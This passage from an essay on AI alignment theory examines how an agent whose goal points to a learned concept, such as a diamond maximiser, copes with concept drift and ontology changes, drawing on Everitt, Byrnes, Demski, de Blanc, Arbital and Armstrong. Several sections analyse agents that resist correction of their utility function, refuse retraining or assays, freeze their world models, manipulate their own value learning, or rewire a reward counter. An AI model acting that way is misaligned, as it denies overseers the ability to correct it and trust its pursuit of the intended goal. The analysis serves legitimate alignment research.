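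Such a change may also come from outside, as when engineers retrain a system. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, and Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or rewrite the agent's program. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions under which the 2016 result holds. The agent must evaluate predicted futures by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how self-modification affects its later behaviour, and its reward function must not itself reward self-modification. An agent that doesn't know how future training will alter its concepts doesn't meet the second condition.

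### Why a realistic agent may want to stop learning

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent can be a problem for its designers even when the theorem applies. If its initial utility function is wrong, it will resist correction. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score. This could leave it stuck with a poor model of the world.

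Their warning about learned values is the most relevant to concepts. Some designers want an agent's utility function to improve as it learns what they value. If they build this as a series of changes to the initial function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The same would be true of a diamond maximiser that scores everything by today's concept and expects further training to revise it. (The conflict need not arise if the goal is a single fixed function of all the evidence.)

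Everitt and colleagues show that an agent whose reward function takes its beliefs as input may want to freeze its world model, even if its utility function never changes. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) represents 90% confidence that a stone is diamond and 10% that it is topaz. After retraining, the world model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of diamond would then give more reward for topaz. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to preserve its current world model.

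The agent can avoid this by changing the reward function whenever the model changes, so that the function reads the second number. That is easy when the numbers have only swapped places. If retraining has added a distinction that the old model couldn't express, the agent first has to work out which part of the new model its goal should use.

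## Agents that score with the present concept and go on learning

An agent could also leave that work undone. It could score every plan with whatever diamond concept it has when it makes the decision, and let ordinary learning change the concept afterwards. On Monday it would judge the whole future by Monday's concept, and on Tuesday by Tuesday's. At time $t$, it picks the plan with the highest value of

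$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t} C_t(s_k)\Big]$$

where $C_t$ counts the things that pass the test the concept uses at time $t$. When $t$ is today, this is the present-test score from the example with the two mines. But tomorrow the agent replaces $C_t$ with $C_{t+1}$ and scores everything again.

Each decision is therefore de re, but over a year the agent's decisions follow its concept as learning changes it. Suppose Tom's taste is slowly shifting from Anna to Beth, though he never tries to change it. On Monday he wants to marry Anna and would refuse a pill that would make him prefer Beth. By Friday he prefers Beth and would refuse a pill that would reverse the change.

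| Agent | Concept that scores a plan | Retrains itself on gravel to raise its score? | Follows its concept after an unplanned change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De dicto | The one it will have later | Yes | Yes |
| Present test, with a stored copy | The one it had at the start | No | No |
| Present concept, still learning | The one it has at that moment | No | Yes |

The difference between the first and last rows is easy to miss in a program. Neither of these lines stores a copy of the concept:

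```
sum(concept(s) for s in predicted_states)           # the concept as it is now
sum(s.agent_concept(s) for s in predicted_states)   # the concept it would have then
```

Retraining will change what both lines compute next week. But only the second makes the gravel plan attractive today, because it uses the concept the agent would have in each predicted state. The second line is also harder to write, since the agent has to predict its later concept and then apply it, so a designer who hadn't thought about the difference would probably write the first.

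### Scoring futures or predicting rewards

A similar contrast appears in work on wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, compared an agent that picks the action it predicts will bring the most reward with one that applies its utility function to the future it predicts.

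Suppose a counter on the quarry wall shows the number of diamonds and sends that number to the agent as its reward. The first agent would get more reward by rewiring the counter to show ten million. The second counts the diamonds in the quarry it predicts, so it would run the presses, which would add a thousand diamonds, rather than spend its time on the counter, which would add none. Demski called preventing this kind of tampering the "easy problem" of wireheading. The solution takes the utility function as given, so it doesn't help anyone find the right one.

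If the utility function is a learned concept, Demski's second agent scores with its present concept, so it has no motive to retrain itself on gravel.

Steven Byrnes argued in an exchange with Demski that a learning agent can have this protection too. He studies the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn in roughly the way a human brain does. Nobody could write out such an agent's utility function, because the world is too complicated. Instead, the agent learns what to value, and its reward function edits those values from outside the agent's planning. When the agent does something bad, the reward function lowers the value of whatever motivated the action. Between edits, the agent plans with the values it has.

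On this account, the agent has no automatic motive to wirehead, though it might come to value wireheading for some other reason, as some people are hedonists. Demski found this reasonable but thought the situation was still a mess, because it is hard to give an agent evidence that would eventually rule out the wireheading interpretation. In the quarry example, as long as the counter worked, "make the counter go up" would fit the editor's corrections just as well as "make diamonds" would.

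### The moon on the ceiling

In 2023 Byrnes applied this way of scoring to a goal pointer. The 2025 essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* summarises the plan, which is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in an AGI's world model and edit the AGI's value system so that the concept becomes a very strong desire. Byrnes compared the result to a person who comes to adore the moon after hearing someone they admire praise it. That person might collect moon-themed trading cards, and would be horrified by a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon.

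Byrnes thought the AGI would not redefine its goal, for example by deciding that "human flourishing" means hydrogen. Someone who loves the moon and hears the villain's threat would not make themselves believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to their ceiling. Changing one's own mind in this way takes planning, and the person would judge the plan by their present values, which rate it as giving up the moon for a piece of paper. The gravel plan scores zero for the same reason.

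However, the reply works only if the agent scores a plan by whether the predicted future contains diamonds, not by how much the plan has to do with diamonds. On Byrnes's simple model, the value of a thought is a kind of weighted average of the values of its parts, so the thought of a moon poster has value because the moon is part of it. The thoughts of a paper moon and of counting gravel as diamond should then have value too. Byrnes added that the thought of the moon's destruction would have a negative value, but was unsure of the mechanism.

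One reader objected that people fail at this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject their arms with a substance that makes them look muscular. More commonly, people who value harmony in their group avoid every argument, which makes the group's conflicts harder to resolve. The reader argued that people can care about the moon only through their concept of it. If that concept covers only a white circle overhead, a paper circle will satisfy them. Telling such people about their mistake may not help, because, judged by their present concept, giving up a circle that is easy to protect for a rock that is far out of reach would be a loss.

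Byrnes answered that several different failures were involved. Designers might attach the value to the wrong concept. An agent might act on a short-term desire that conflicts with its long-term ones, or it might want the right thing and be wrong about how to get it. Byrnes also argued that we can value things we can't perceive, since someone can care about creatures too far away for anyone ever to observe.

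The objection still has force, because an agent with a mistaken concept will use that concept to judge any correction, as the present-test agent did when it turned the assayer away.

Some of the human cases look more like deliberate redefinition. The reader added that people under stress will cling to an easier version of a goal even though they would prefer not to. This is probably because they also want other things, such as comfort, and the easier version serves those. Byrnes suggests setting the value of everything except human flourishing to zero, which would remove these competing desires at first. But he expects that a real agent would have to value useful habits such as recharging its batteries, so some competing desires would return.

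### Freezing desires while beliefs change

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the 2023 plan, mainly because concepts change. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning processes in a brain-like AGI: one updates its beliefs, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other updates its desires, as when a person enjoys a new activity and wants to do it again. Designers could switch off desire updates, or limit them so that no other desire ever becomes as strong as the one they inserted, but they could not switch off belief updates, because an AGI has to keep learning about the world to get anything important done.

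Switching off the second process would hold the goal pointer in place, but the concept it points to would keep changing. Byrnes describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that shift as the AGI learns and thinks, and compares a motivation system based on one to a building on "shifting sand".

When the AGI meets a case that fits some of these associations and not others, Byrnes thinks its response depends on the code. The AGI might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike all its options and do nothing. It might also abandon the old concept and build new ones, which would start out with no value attached. If the diamond agent came to think only in terms of crystal lattices and stopped using its diamond concept, its goal pointer would be intact, but no plan would score anything.

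Byrnes also argues that this problem looks smaller to us than it is. When we ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, we consult our own sense of what is good, so our concept seems to extend easily to any case. An AGI without human social instincts would have no such sense to consult. The illusion is weaker for diamonds, because our approval of a stone doesn't usually affect whether we classify it as diamond.

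*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents the problem as a dilemma. Suppose an AGI learns its reactions from a system that labels things as good or bad. If the labels keep coming, new technology will eventually produce cases in which they no longer match what the designers meant. (This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) If the labels stop, the AGI's picture of the world will still change, until its earlier lessons no longer mean what they used to.

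Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards continued updating, partly because people already live that way. An AGI that mostly thinks and gives advice could postpone the changes that new technology brings, although thinking hard can also change an ontology by itself. Byrnes expects the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values important to it, which would require it to see the relevant changes coming.

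A designer could also pause updates only in certain situations. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests that human compassion works partly like this, because we learn it from people who are physically present and don't unlearn it when they are absent. A designer could let the agent's diamond test change only when an assayer is there to check it. The other concepts the test depends on, such as "clear" or "scratches glass", could still change. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that pausing updates doesn't by itself make an agent kind, and can just as well produce something like a phobia.

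### Planned edits and unplanned drift

An agent can score a change to its concept only if it predicts the change. It predicts the edits it plans itself, and it may also foresee a change that would be a side effect of something else. Byrnes, for example, avoids cigarettes because he fears becoming addicted. He also describes a man in the middle of a long disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him at peace with the world exactly as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. A diamond agent could likewise avoid an archive of mislabelled gravel pictures.

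If the agent doesn't foresee a change, however, no plan loses points for it. Such changes can be small and still add up. Suppose each update to the diamond concept keeps 98% of what is left of its original coverage and adds some other things. After $n$ updates, the share of the original coverage that remains is

$$0.98^n$$

About 82% of the original coverage remains after 10 updates, and about 36% after 50. But an engineer who compared each version only with the previous one would never find a loss of more than 2% of the original coverage.

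The calculation assumes that the concept never regains lost items. If each lost item instead had a 2% chance of returning at every update, about 56% of the original coverage would remain after 50 updates, and the share would eventually settle at half. An agent that keeps encountering real diamonds and learning from them should therefore drift less than one that learns mostly from its own predictions.

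Learning is also useful, so an agent that foresaw the drift might accept some of it. Suppose each of the first ten updates lets the agent make 5% more of whatever it then counts as diamond, and the later updates don't help. If its output is a fair sample of what its concept covers, then after ten updates its output of things that pass the original test is

$$(1.05\times0.98)^{10}\approx1.33$$

times what it was at the start. Over the next forty updates, this falls to about 0.59 times the starting level. An agent that foresaw all this would allow ten updates and then stop learning. One that didn't foresee the drift would have no reason to stop. It wouldn't regret the result either, because by its latest concept it is making 1.63 times as much as it did at the start.

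An agent will rarely know exactly how its concept will change, because that would require knowing what it is about to learn. But it might know how fast the concept will change. If it expects the concept to lose about 2% of its coverage with each update, it already has a reason to want a safeguard. Byrnes mentions that an AGI could build itself a button for pausing, inspecting and reversing updates to its desires before they take effect, and an agent could use the same device on its concepts.

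The result of such a check depends on which earlier version the agent uses for comparison. If it compares each update with the last one it accepted, and allows a 2% loss, all fifty will pass. If it compares each update with a copy it saved at the start, and allows a 10% loss, it will accept the fifth, which leaves about 90.4% of the original, and reject the sixth, which leaves 88.6%. With the saved copy, it behaves like a present-test agent that tolerates some loss. The agent can't tell from the percentage alone whether an update was a correction.

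The agent may not be a fair judge of its own updates. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. A diamond agent could influence what it learned without refusing any update, by choosing which quarries to visit. Armstrong finds a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, but says this approach may be too restrictive for agents in general.

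### Considering later changes or ignoring them

The realistic and ignorant agents of the 2016 paper have close counterparts in Everitt and colleagues' study of reward tampering. A "TI-considering" agent foresees that a changed reward function will change its later choices, and a "TI-ignoring" agent doesn't. (TI stands for time inconsistency.)

To see what this means for learning, take the black stones again, which the agent would dig up instead of mine A if the assayer taught it to count them. Suppose the assay is free:

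| Agent | Score for digging mine A untested | Score for the free assay |
|---|---|---|
| Considering | **10** | 5 |
| Ignoring | 10 | 10 |

The considering agent refuses the assay. The ignoring agent is indifferent, because it expects to dig mine A whatever the assayer finds. That expectation is wrong, and the agent will bring home an average of only five stones that pass its old test. If the assayer offered clear stones in return for accepting the assay, one would persuade the ignoring agent, while the considering agent would want more than five.

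Scoring by the present concept removes the motive to deliberately edit that concept so that gravel counts as diamond, but only a considering agent has a reason to avoid the edit. If the edit takes no time, an ignoring agent scores the future at 1,000 diamonds with or without it, because it expects to run its presses afterwards as usual. It would accept the edit in return for one extra diamond, and would then leave its presses off, because by its new concept it would already have ten million diamonds. Byrnes's moon lover must be of the considering type, because they refuse to believe in the paper moon when they realise that they would stop protecting the real one.

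Even a considering agent can miss a change to its concept. It might refuse every edit it recognises as an edit and still drift, because it treats each new batch of pictures as harmless. An ignoring agent would keep learning even if somebody told it about the drift, since it doesn't expect its later choices to depend on its later concept.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats goal preservation as a very strong default for AGIs, though not an inevitable one. Designers who plan to keep training an agent therefore may not be able to rely on it being the ignoring type.

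### Testing a pointer as the network keeps training

In a neural network, the goal pointer could be a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept in the network's internal activity), a reward head (an output layer that turns this activity into a score), or a steering vector (a pattern added to the activity to push the network's behaviour towards a concept). Each depends on how the network represented the concept when the pointer was built, and further training can change that representation.

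A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that holds such a pointer fixed, trains the network further, and measures whether the pointer still tracks the same concept. A simple version would use a probe for diamonds. After the extra training, researchers would show the network a set of stones and compare the probe's classifications with the network's answers and a gemmologist's.

If the network still agrees with the gemmologist on about 95% of the stones, but the probe now agrees with each of them on only about 70%, the network has kept its concept and the pointer no longer picks it out. An agent that used this probe as its goal would be pursuing something other than its own diamond concept. If instead the probe agrees with the network on about 95% of the stones, and both agree with the gemmologist on only about 70%, the concept has changed and the pointer still picks it out.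 We should expect this drift from an agent that scores by its present concept. The result would also depend on the gemmologist's labels, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether a laboratory-grown diamond counts.

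## When a changed concept is a correction and when it is a new concept

Suppose the gemmologist does count laboratory-grown stones, and the agent's concept comes to include them. This change may refine the concept, or it may replace it with one that refers to something else. An agent whose goal is tied to the kind its concept refers to now needs to know which, because it has a reason to accept refinements and resist replacements. Scientists' concepts have changed in both ways, and some changes fit neither description well.

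### Four kinds of change

An agent might want as many diamonds, fish or pieces of jade as possible, or as much phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released.

| Change | De dicto | Present test | Present kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague boundary becomes sharp (how small can a diamond be?) | Hopes for a low limit, then crushes its stones | Treats specks as it does today | Can adopt any limit in the vague range |
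| A mistake is corrected (whales are not fish) | Avoids the lesson, which would lower its count | Goes on counting whales | Stops counting whales |
| One concept becomes two (jade is jadeite or nephrite) | Collects whatever its pointer now leads to | Goes on collecting both | Jadeite, nephrite, or either |
| There was nothing there (phlogiston) | Collects whatever the concept comes to pick out | Goes on collecting charcoal | No answer |

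A single carbon atom is not a diamond and a pea-sized crystal is, but the ordinary concept doesn't specify the minimum size. If a trade body rules that a diamond must be at least a tenth of a millimetre across, it is making a choice rather than a discovery, because another limit would have fit the old concept equally well. On the present-kind reading, the agent could accept any of these limits. It doesn't need to choose one if the same plan is best under every limit it might adopt.

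In the whale case, the change is a correction if the concept of fish referred to a biological group from the start. An agent that learned the concept from pictures of finned sea animals, including a few whales, was then wrong about whales, and an anatomy lesson helps it get what it already wanted. But people have disagreed about what "fish" refers to. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law on fish oil covered whale oil. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the law did cover whale oil. If "fish" meant anything with fins that lives in the sea, the naturalist was proposing a new concept under an old name.

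Jade is a harder case. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. An agent that learns this after collecting jade could go on to collect jadeite, nephrite or both, and the chemistry gives it no reason to prefer any of these options.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that something similar had happened to Newton's word "mass". Relativity theory distinguishes a body's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed. Newton believed that mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity Newton's word referred to, and that it referred "partially" to each. On this view, Newton's statements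 about mass are true if they are true of both quantities, false if they are false of both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

We can apply this to plans. Suppose an agent with Newton's concept wants as much mass as possible in a laboratory that contains one 10 kg ball:

| Plan | Rest mass (kg) | Relativistic mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the ball alone | 10 | 10 |
| Add a 1 kg weight | 11 | 11 |
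| Accelerate the ball to 60% of the speed of light | 10 | 12.5 |

Adding the weight is better than doing nothing, whichever quantity we use. But there is no answer to whether the agent should add the weight or accelerate the ball. So under partial reference, the agent still has a definite ranking wherever all the candidate quantities give the same one.

There are no candidates for phlogiston. Chemists thought charcoal was rich in it, because charcoal burns and leaves little ash, but no such substance exists, so every plan produces none of it. The agent would stop preferring some plans to others only if it were completely certain of this. Suppose it still gives phlogiston a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, and would count each tonne of charcoal as a tonne of phlogiston if it were. A plan to make 1,000 tonnes of charcoal then scores 1 and a plan to make 500 tonnes scores 0.5. The agent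 makes as much charcoal as it did when it was sure phlogiston existed, because multiplying every score by the same small number doesn't change their order. The discovery affects its behaviour only if it has some other goal.

### Translating the goal into a new world model

An agent whose concept has broken down could try to translate its old goal into the new terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which Bostrom cites for this purpose, contains a method for doing this. De Blanc considers an agent whose goal is defined by the states of its world model. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an "ontological crisis". For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms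 are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all.

Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The old utility function $U$ gives a number to each state in $O_0$. De Blanc's idea is to find a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and to score a new state by translating it first:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U\circ\phi$$

The map can be uncertain, with one new state corresponding to a mixture of old ones. It should depend only on how the states behave, not on their names. If the two models have the same structure, the map should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

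To make this precise, de Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. There is also a second map, here called $\psi$, from old states to new ones. Suppose we start with a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. So the method picks the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

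$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\big)$$

The subscripts show which ontology a matrix belongs to. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the two sets are identical. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the matrices clash. This version follows the description in the paper's text.)

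De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

A simple search from random starting points found several solutions. In the best of ten runs, $\phi$ matched the five new places to the four old ones like this:

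| New place | Old place 1 (left end) | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the old corridor matches the same end of the new, longer one. The new middle place is about half the old second place and half the old third. The old goal gave a score of 1 to the right end and 0 to the other places. Translated through $\phi$, it gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to the rest. The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the new corridor, as most people would have said.

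That goal was easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third place from the left. In the old corridor this was also the place next to the right end, but in the new one these are different places. The same map gives the third place a score of 0.496 and the fourth a score of 1, so the agent would stand next to the right end. This is a small version of the jade problem, and the method solves it by choosing the place that behaves more like the old one. It doesn't account for any reason the person who set the goal may have had for choosing the third place from the left, such as a light switch on the wall.

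The method uses a de re reading. It keeps the old utility function, and the agent works out what each new state would have been in the old terms. This also removes the reward for counting gravel as diamond. If the agent relabels gravel as diamond but predicts the stones' behavior as before, the best map leaves every state where it was, and gravel is still worth nothing. Of the two de re versions, the method is closer to the present kind, since it allows that the agent was wrong about the corridor and looks for what its goal was about. But it identifies this only by a state's role in the agent's predictions.

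Two states that behave alike under every action and produce the same sensor readings are therefore interchangeable, even if the goal values only one of them. An example would be a real diamond and a perfect fake in sealed boxes that nobody can open. The numbers that $\phi$ assigns to a new state must also add up to one, so the method always matches a new state to some mixture of old ones and can't return the answer "nothing". Applied to phlogiston, it would match the states of modern chemistry to those of phlogiston chemistry as well as it could, and charcoal would probably still count as rich in phlogiston. The mismatch left over after the search might serve as a warning that the old concept has no good successor, but de Blanc doesn't use it for that.

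De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths.

### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the diamond maximiser the standard example of this problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, works through a version in which the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. Their agent's world model represents each atom as a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent has unlimited computing power and considers every possible universe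 made of such atoms, giving more weight to the simpler ones that fit its observations.

Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on wanting diamonds. This agent can't reach that conclusion, because none of the universes it considers contains a nucleus. The simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, made of basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would therefore try to make diamonds in the world outside this imaginary computer. It is not obvious what that would lead it to do in our world.

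Letting the agent believe in nuclei wouldn't be enough. If its utility function still gives the same score to every universe without basic carbon atoms, its choices depend only on the small remaining chance that basic carbon exists. Arbital points out that this leads to exactly the same behaviour. The agent is like the one that keeps making charcoal in case phlogiston is real.

On the present-kind reading, the agent should treat this discovery like the lesson about whales, since diamonds had been made of nuclei and electrons all along. Arbital calls the missing step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc's map is a candidate for very small models, though nobody could run it on a model of a quarry.

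Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the old concept. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, and in 2024 British engineers made a diamond from it for use in long-lived batteries. It is also radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. A carbon-14 diamond loses about one atom in eight thousand each year. An agent that counts its diamonds at the end of the year might not care about this, but one that wants them to last for a million years probably should. Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and abilities, we can see that chimpanzees have some of these and lack others, but we can't work out from facts about brains how much to care.

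The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but its concept of "programmer" may also depend on carbon atoms, in which case it would face the same problem when it tries to find them. The article also calls for an agent that treats the boundaries of what it values as a historical fact, not as something in its own future that it can influence, which rules out a de dicto reading.

One reader objected that the whole difficulty comes from writing the definition of diamond by hand. The reader argued that an agent that once learned what a programmer is can use the same mechanism to learn what a programmer is under the new physics. This is a good reply for goals that point at learned concepts, although the relearned concept may not be the same as the original. Such an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics, and its goal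 will have to carry over to that representation too.

### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that other thing in the same way. Its main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and wants the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. The species' scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members conclude that heat doesn't exist, and despair. Others conclude that heat was the motion of particles all along, and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

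Yudkowsky recommends the second response, but admits that consistency alone doesn't require it. An agent that has erased every feeling about warmth is consistent and has no wish to get those feelings back, and an agent that values the motion of particles is consistent too. He addresses his argument to someone who is still confused and could go either way, and appeals to the thought that ending up valuing nothing would be a strange choice.

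This default gives a definite result for heat because heat corresponds closely to one physical quantity. It would give less guidance if the species had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as valuable warmth. The species might then value two unrelated physical things, or decide on reflection that it never cared about the peppers in the same way.

When a concept turns out to refer to nothing, the article adds an option. Suppose the species believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that caloric is what makes warmth good. Since caloric doesn't exist, the species could give up on warmth, or look for whatever is most like a fluid that flows between objects, which might be electricity. Or it could go back to the feelings it had about warmth before it thought of caloric, and attach those to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky finds the last option the most natural when a false belief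 led people to the concept. A belief in private property, by contrast, need not depend on any mistake about physics, so someone who holds it can carry the whole theory over to a world of atoms.

An agent can go back in this way only if it has something earlier to consult. The designers of a phlogiston agent might have shown it charcoal, oil and dry wood and marked them as good. If the agent has kept those examples, it could conclude that the designers wanted fuel, but if it has only a goal pointer and a concept of phlogiston, it has nothing else to consult.

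### Several acceptable continuations

Stuart Armstrong argues that we should often expect more than one acceptable answer. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts underlying a goal break down. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending those concepts past the point where they break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, defines it as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extrapolate it.

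Armstrong places changes to concepts on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour. At the other are changes of ontology that leave it unclear what to do. Newton's concept of energy has one real successor in Einstein's physics. Temperature has at least two, because the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy and the neuroscientist's account of feeling hot both developed from "it feels hot today". According to Armstrong, the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no successor, though the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, replied that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree about what they are. Perhaps the everyday concepts survived and only the theory about them failed, just as the concept of warmth survived the failure of caloric theory.

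Armstrong's company built a test with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". An AI could learn to sort them by the face or by the word, and the training pictures don't show which is right. When the AI later sees smiling faces marked "sad", it should detect that the two features no longer match and produce both candidate ways of sorting. Armstrong says that much of the information needed for this comes from unlabelled pictures. A picture has hundreds of features that an AI could sort by, and the new pictures show which of them don't always occur together.

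The agent still has to act when it has several candidates. Armstrong suggests that it could ask people, or choose a cautious mixture, for example by adding up the logarithms of the candidate scores. Suppose our jade collector has 12 hours, and it takes two hours to find a piece of jadeite and one hour to find a piece of nephrite. An agent that counts both equally would collect 12 pieces of nephrite, which would be worthless if its goal was really about jadeite. With $J$ pieces of jadeite and $N$ of nephrite, the cautious agent instead maximises

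$$\log J+\log N \quad\text{where}\quad 2J+N=12$$

and collects 3 pieces of jadeite and 6 of nephrite. That is half of what it could have had on either interpretation.

Armstrong describes this mixture as a placeholder for a better method. It fails if one of the candidates is empty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity whatever the agent does. Filan also objected that someone who wants a large bank balance could in principle want it only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and want a small one after that. No mixture of these two wishes will satisfy both once the record reaches that length. Armstrong's answer is to ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points to them, as scientists ignore the hypothesis that gravity will reverse next Tuesday.

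Armstrong also stresses that nobody knows how well extrapolation works for human values, and he sees this as a question more for experiment than for theory. He still considers the problem central. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), he calls the ability to extrapolate values "value generalisation" and proposes that a small research team try to build it into AI systems deliberately.

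### A test, and a case that defeats it

In the same AXRP interview, Armstrong gives an exact test, using the ideal gas laws, which relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. A newer model describes the gas as atoms bouncing around. If this model gives the same relations on average, the change is a "pure refinement", which adds detail and contradicts nothing. If the gas contains different types of atom, the averages may not match, in which case the new model also reveals errors in the old one. This test is too strict for our purposes, because the lesson about whales contradicts the old concept and we would still want to call it a refinement.

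The cases suggest a looser test. We could keep the examples from which an agent first learned its concept, give them to a learner that already has the new world model, and see what concept the learner forms. If it forms the changed concept, the change was a refinement. This test resembles a thought experiment in *Rescuing the utility function*, in which you imagine that you had always known the truth and ask what you would have grown up valuing.

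The nuclear physics case passes, because a learner that knows about nuclei and sees a tray of diamonds would form a concept of diamonds made of nuclei. Retraining on gravel fails, because the original examples contained no gravel. The whale case passes if there were two whales among a thousand fish, because the learner would probably treat the whales as mislabelled, but it might fail if half the examples were whales. With phlogiston, the learner would see charcoal, oil and wood and form a concept of fuel. That is a sensible goal to go back to, but it isn't strictly a refinement, because the old concept referred to nothing.

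The learner needs to start from the examples rather than the old sorting rule. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes a child who has seen only small black dogs, and no other small black things. The rule "small and black" correctly sorts everything the child has seen, but elsewhere it would count black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles. Generalising from the dogs themselves would lead to the usual concept. The same essay recalls that Plato supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds, until Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" without stopping to consider whether the chicken was human, so his concept of a human had never been the rule he stated.

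But an agent that keeps learning may extend its concept from whatever the concept now covers, rather than from its first examples. The essay shows how this can go wrong. The child who knows only small black dogs next meets wolves and Saint Bernards, and might reasonably count them all as dogs. If the child then starts from this larger group when it meets every other animal, the natural extension is a category that includes both dogs and wolves. Had the child gone straight from the small black dogs to the full range of animals, it would have ended up with only dogs. Each step passes the test, but the result depends on the order in which the animals appeared. One reader found the general point plausible but this example unconvincing, and the example does depend on what we think a child would find natural.

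Always going back to the original examples would not repair the test, as the case of jade shows. Chinese carvers worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite from Burma reached them in quantity in the eighteenth century, and they came to treat it as jade too. Suppose an agent learned its concept from the older carvings, all of them nephrite, and now knows the chemistry of both minerals. It will form a concept of nephrite if it prefers narrow categories, or of tough, translucent stone that takes a fine polish, including jadeite, if it prefers broad ones. Both concepts fit every original example, and neither depends on a factual error about the stones. Two agents could therefore start with the same concept, pass the same test and disagree about a warehouse full of jadeite. One would guard the jadeite, and the other would throw it out to make room for nephrite.

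## What settles which kind a concept refers to

On the present-kind reading, the two agents that disagree about the jadeite can't both be right about what they want. If one of them is right, some fact must have determined, before either agent saw any jadeite, whether the old concept referred to nephrite alone or to a broader kind. The sorting test can't have determined this, because testing for nephrite and testing for the broader kind gave the same result on every stone the agents had seen.

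Philosophers have suggested several facts that might determine which kind a concept refers to. Most of them were writing about people and words, so applying their theories to an agent's concept is an extrapolation.

### Contact with samples

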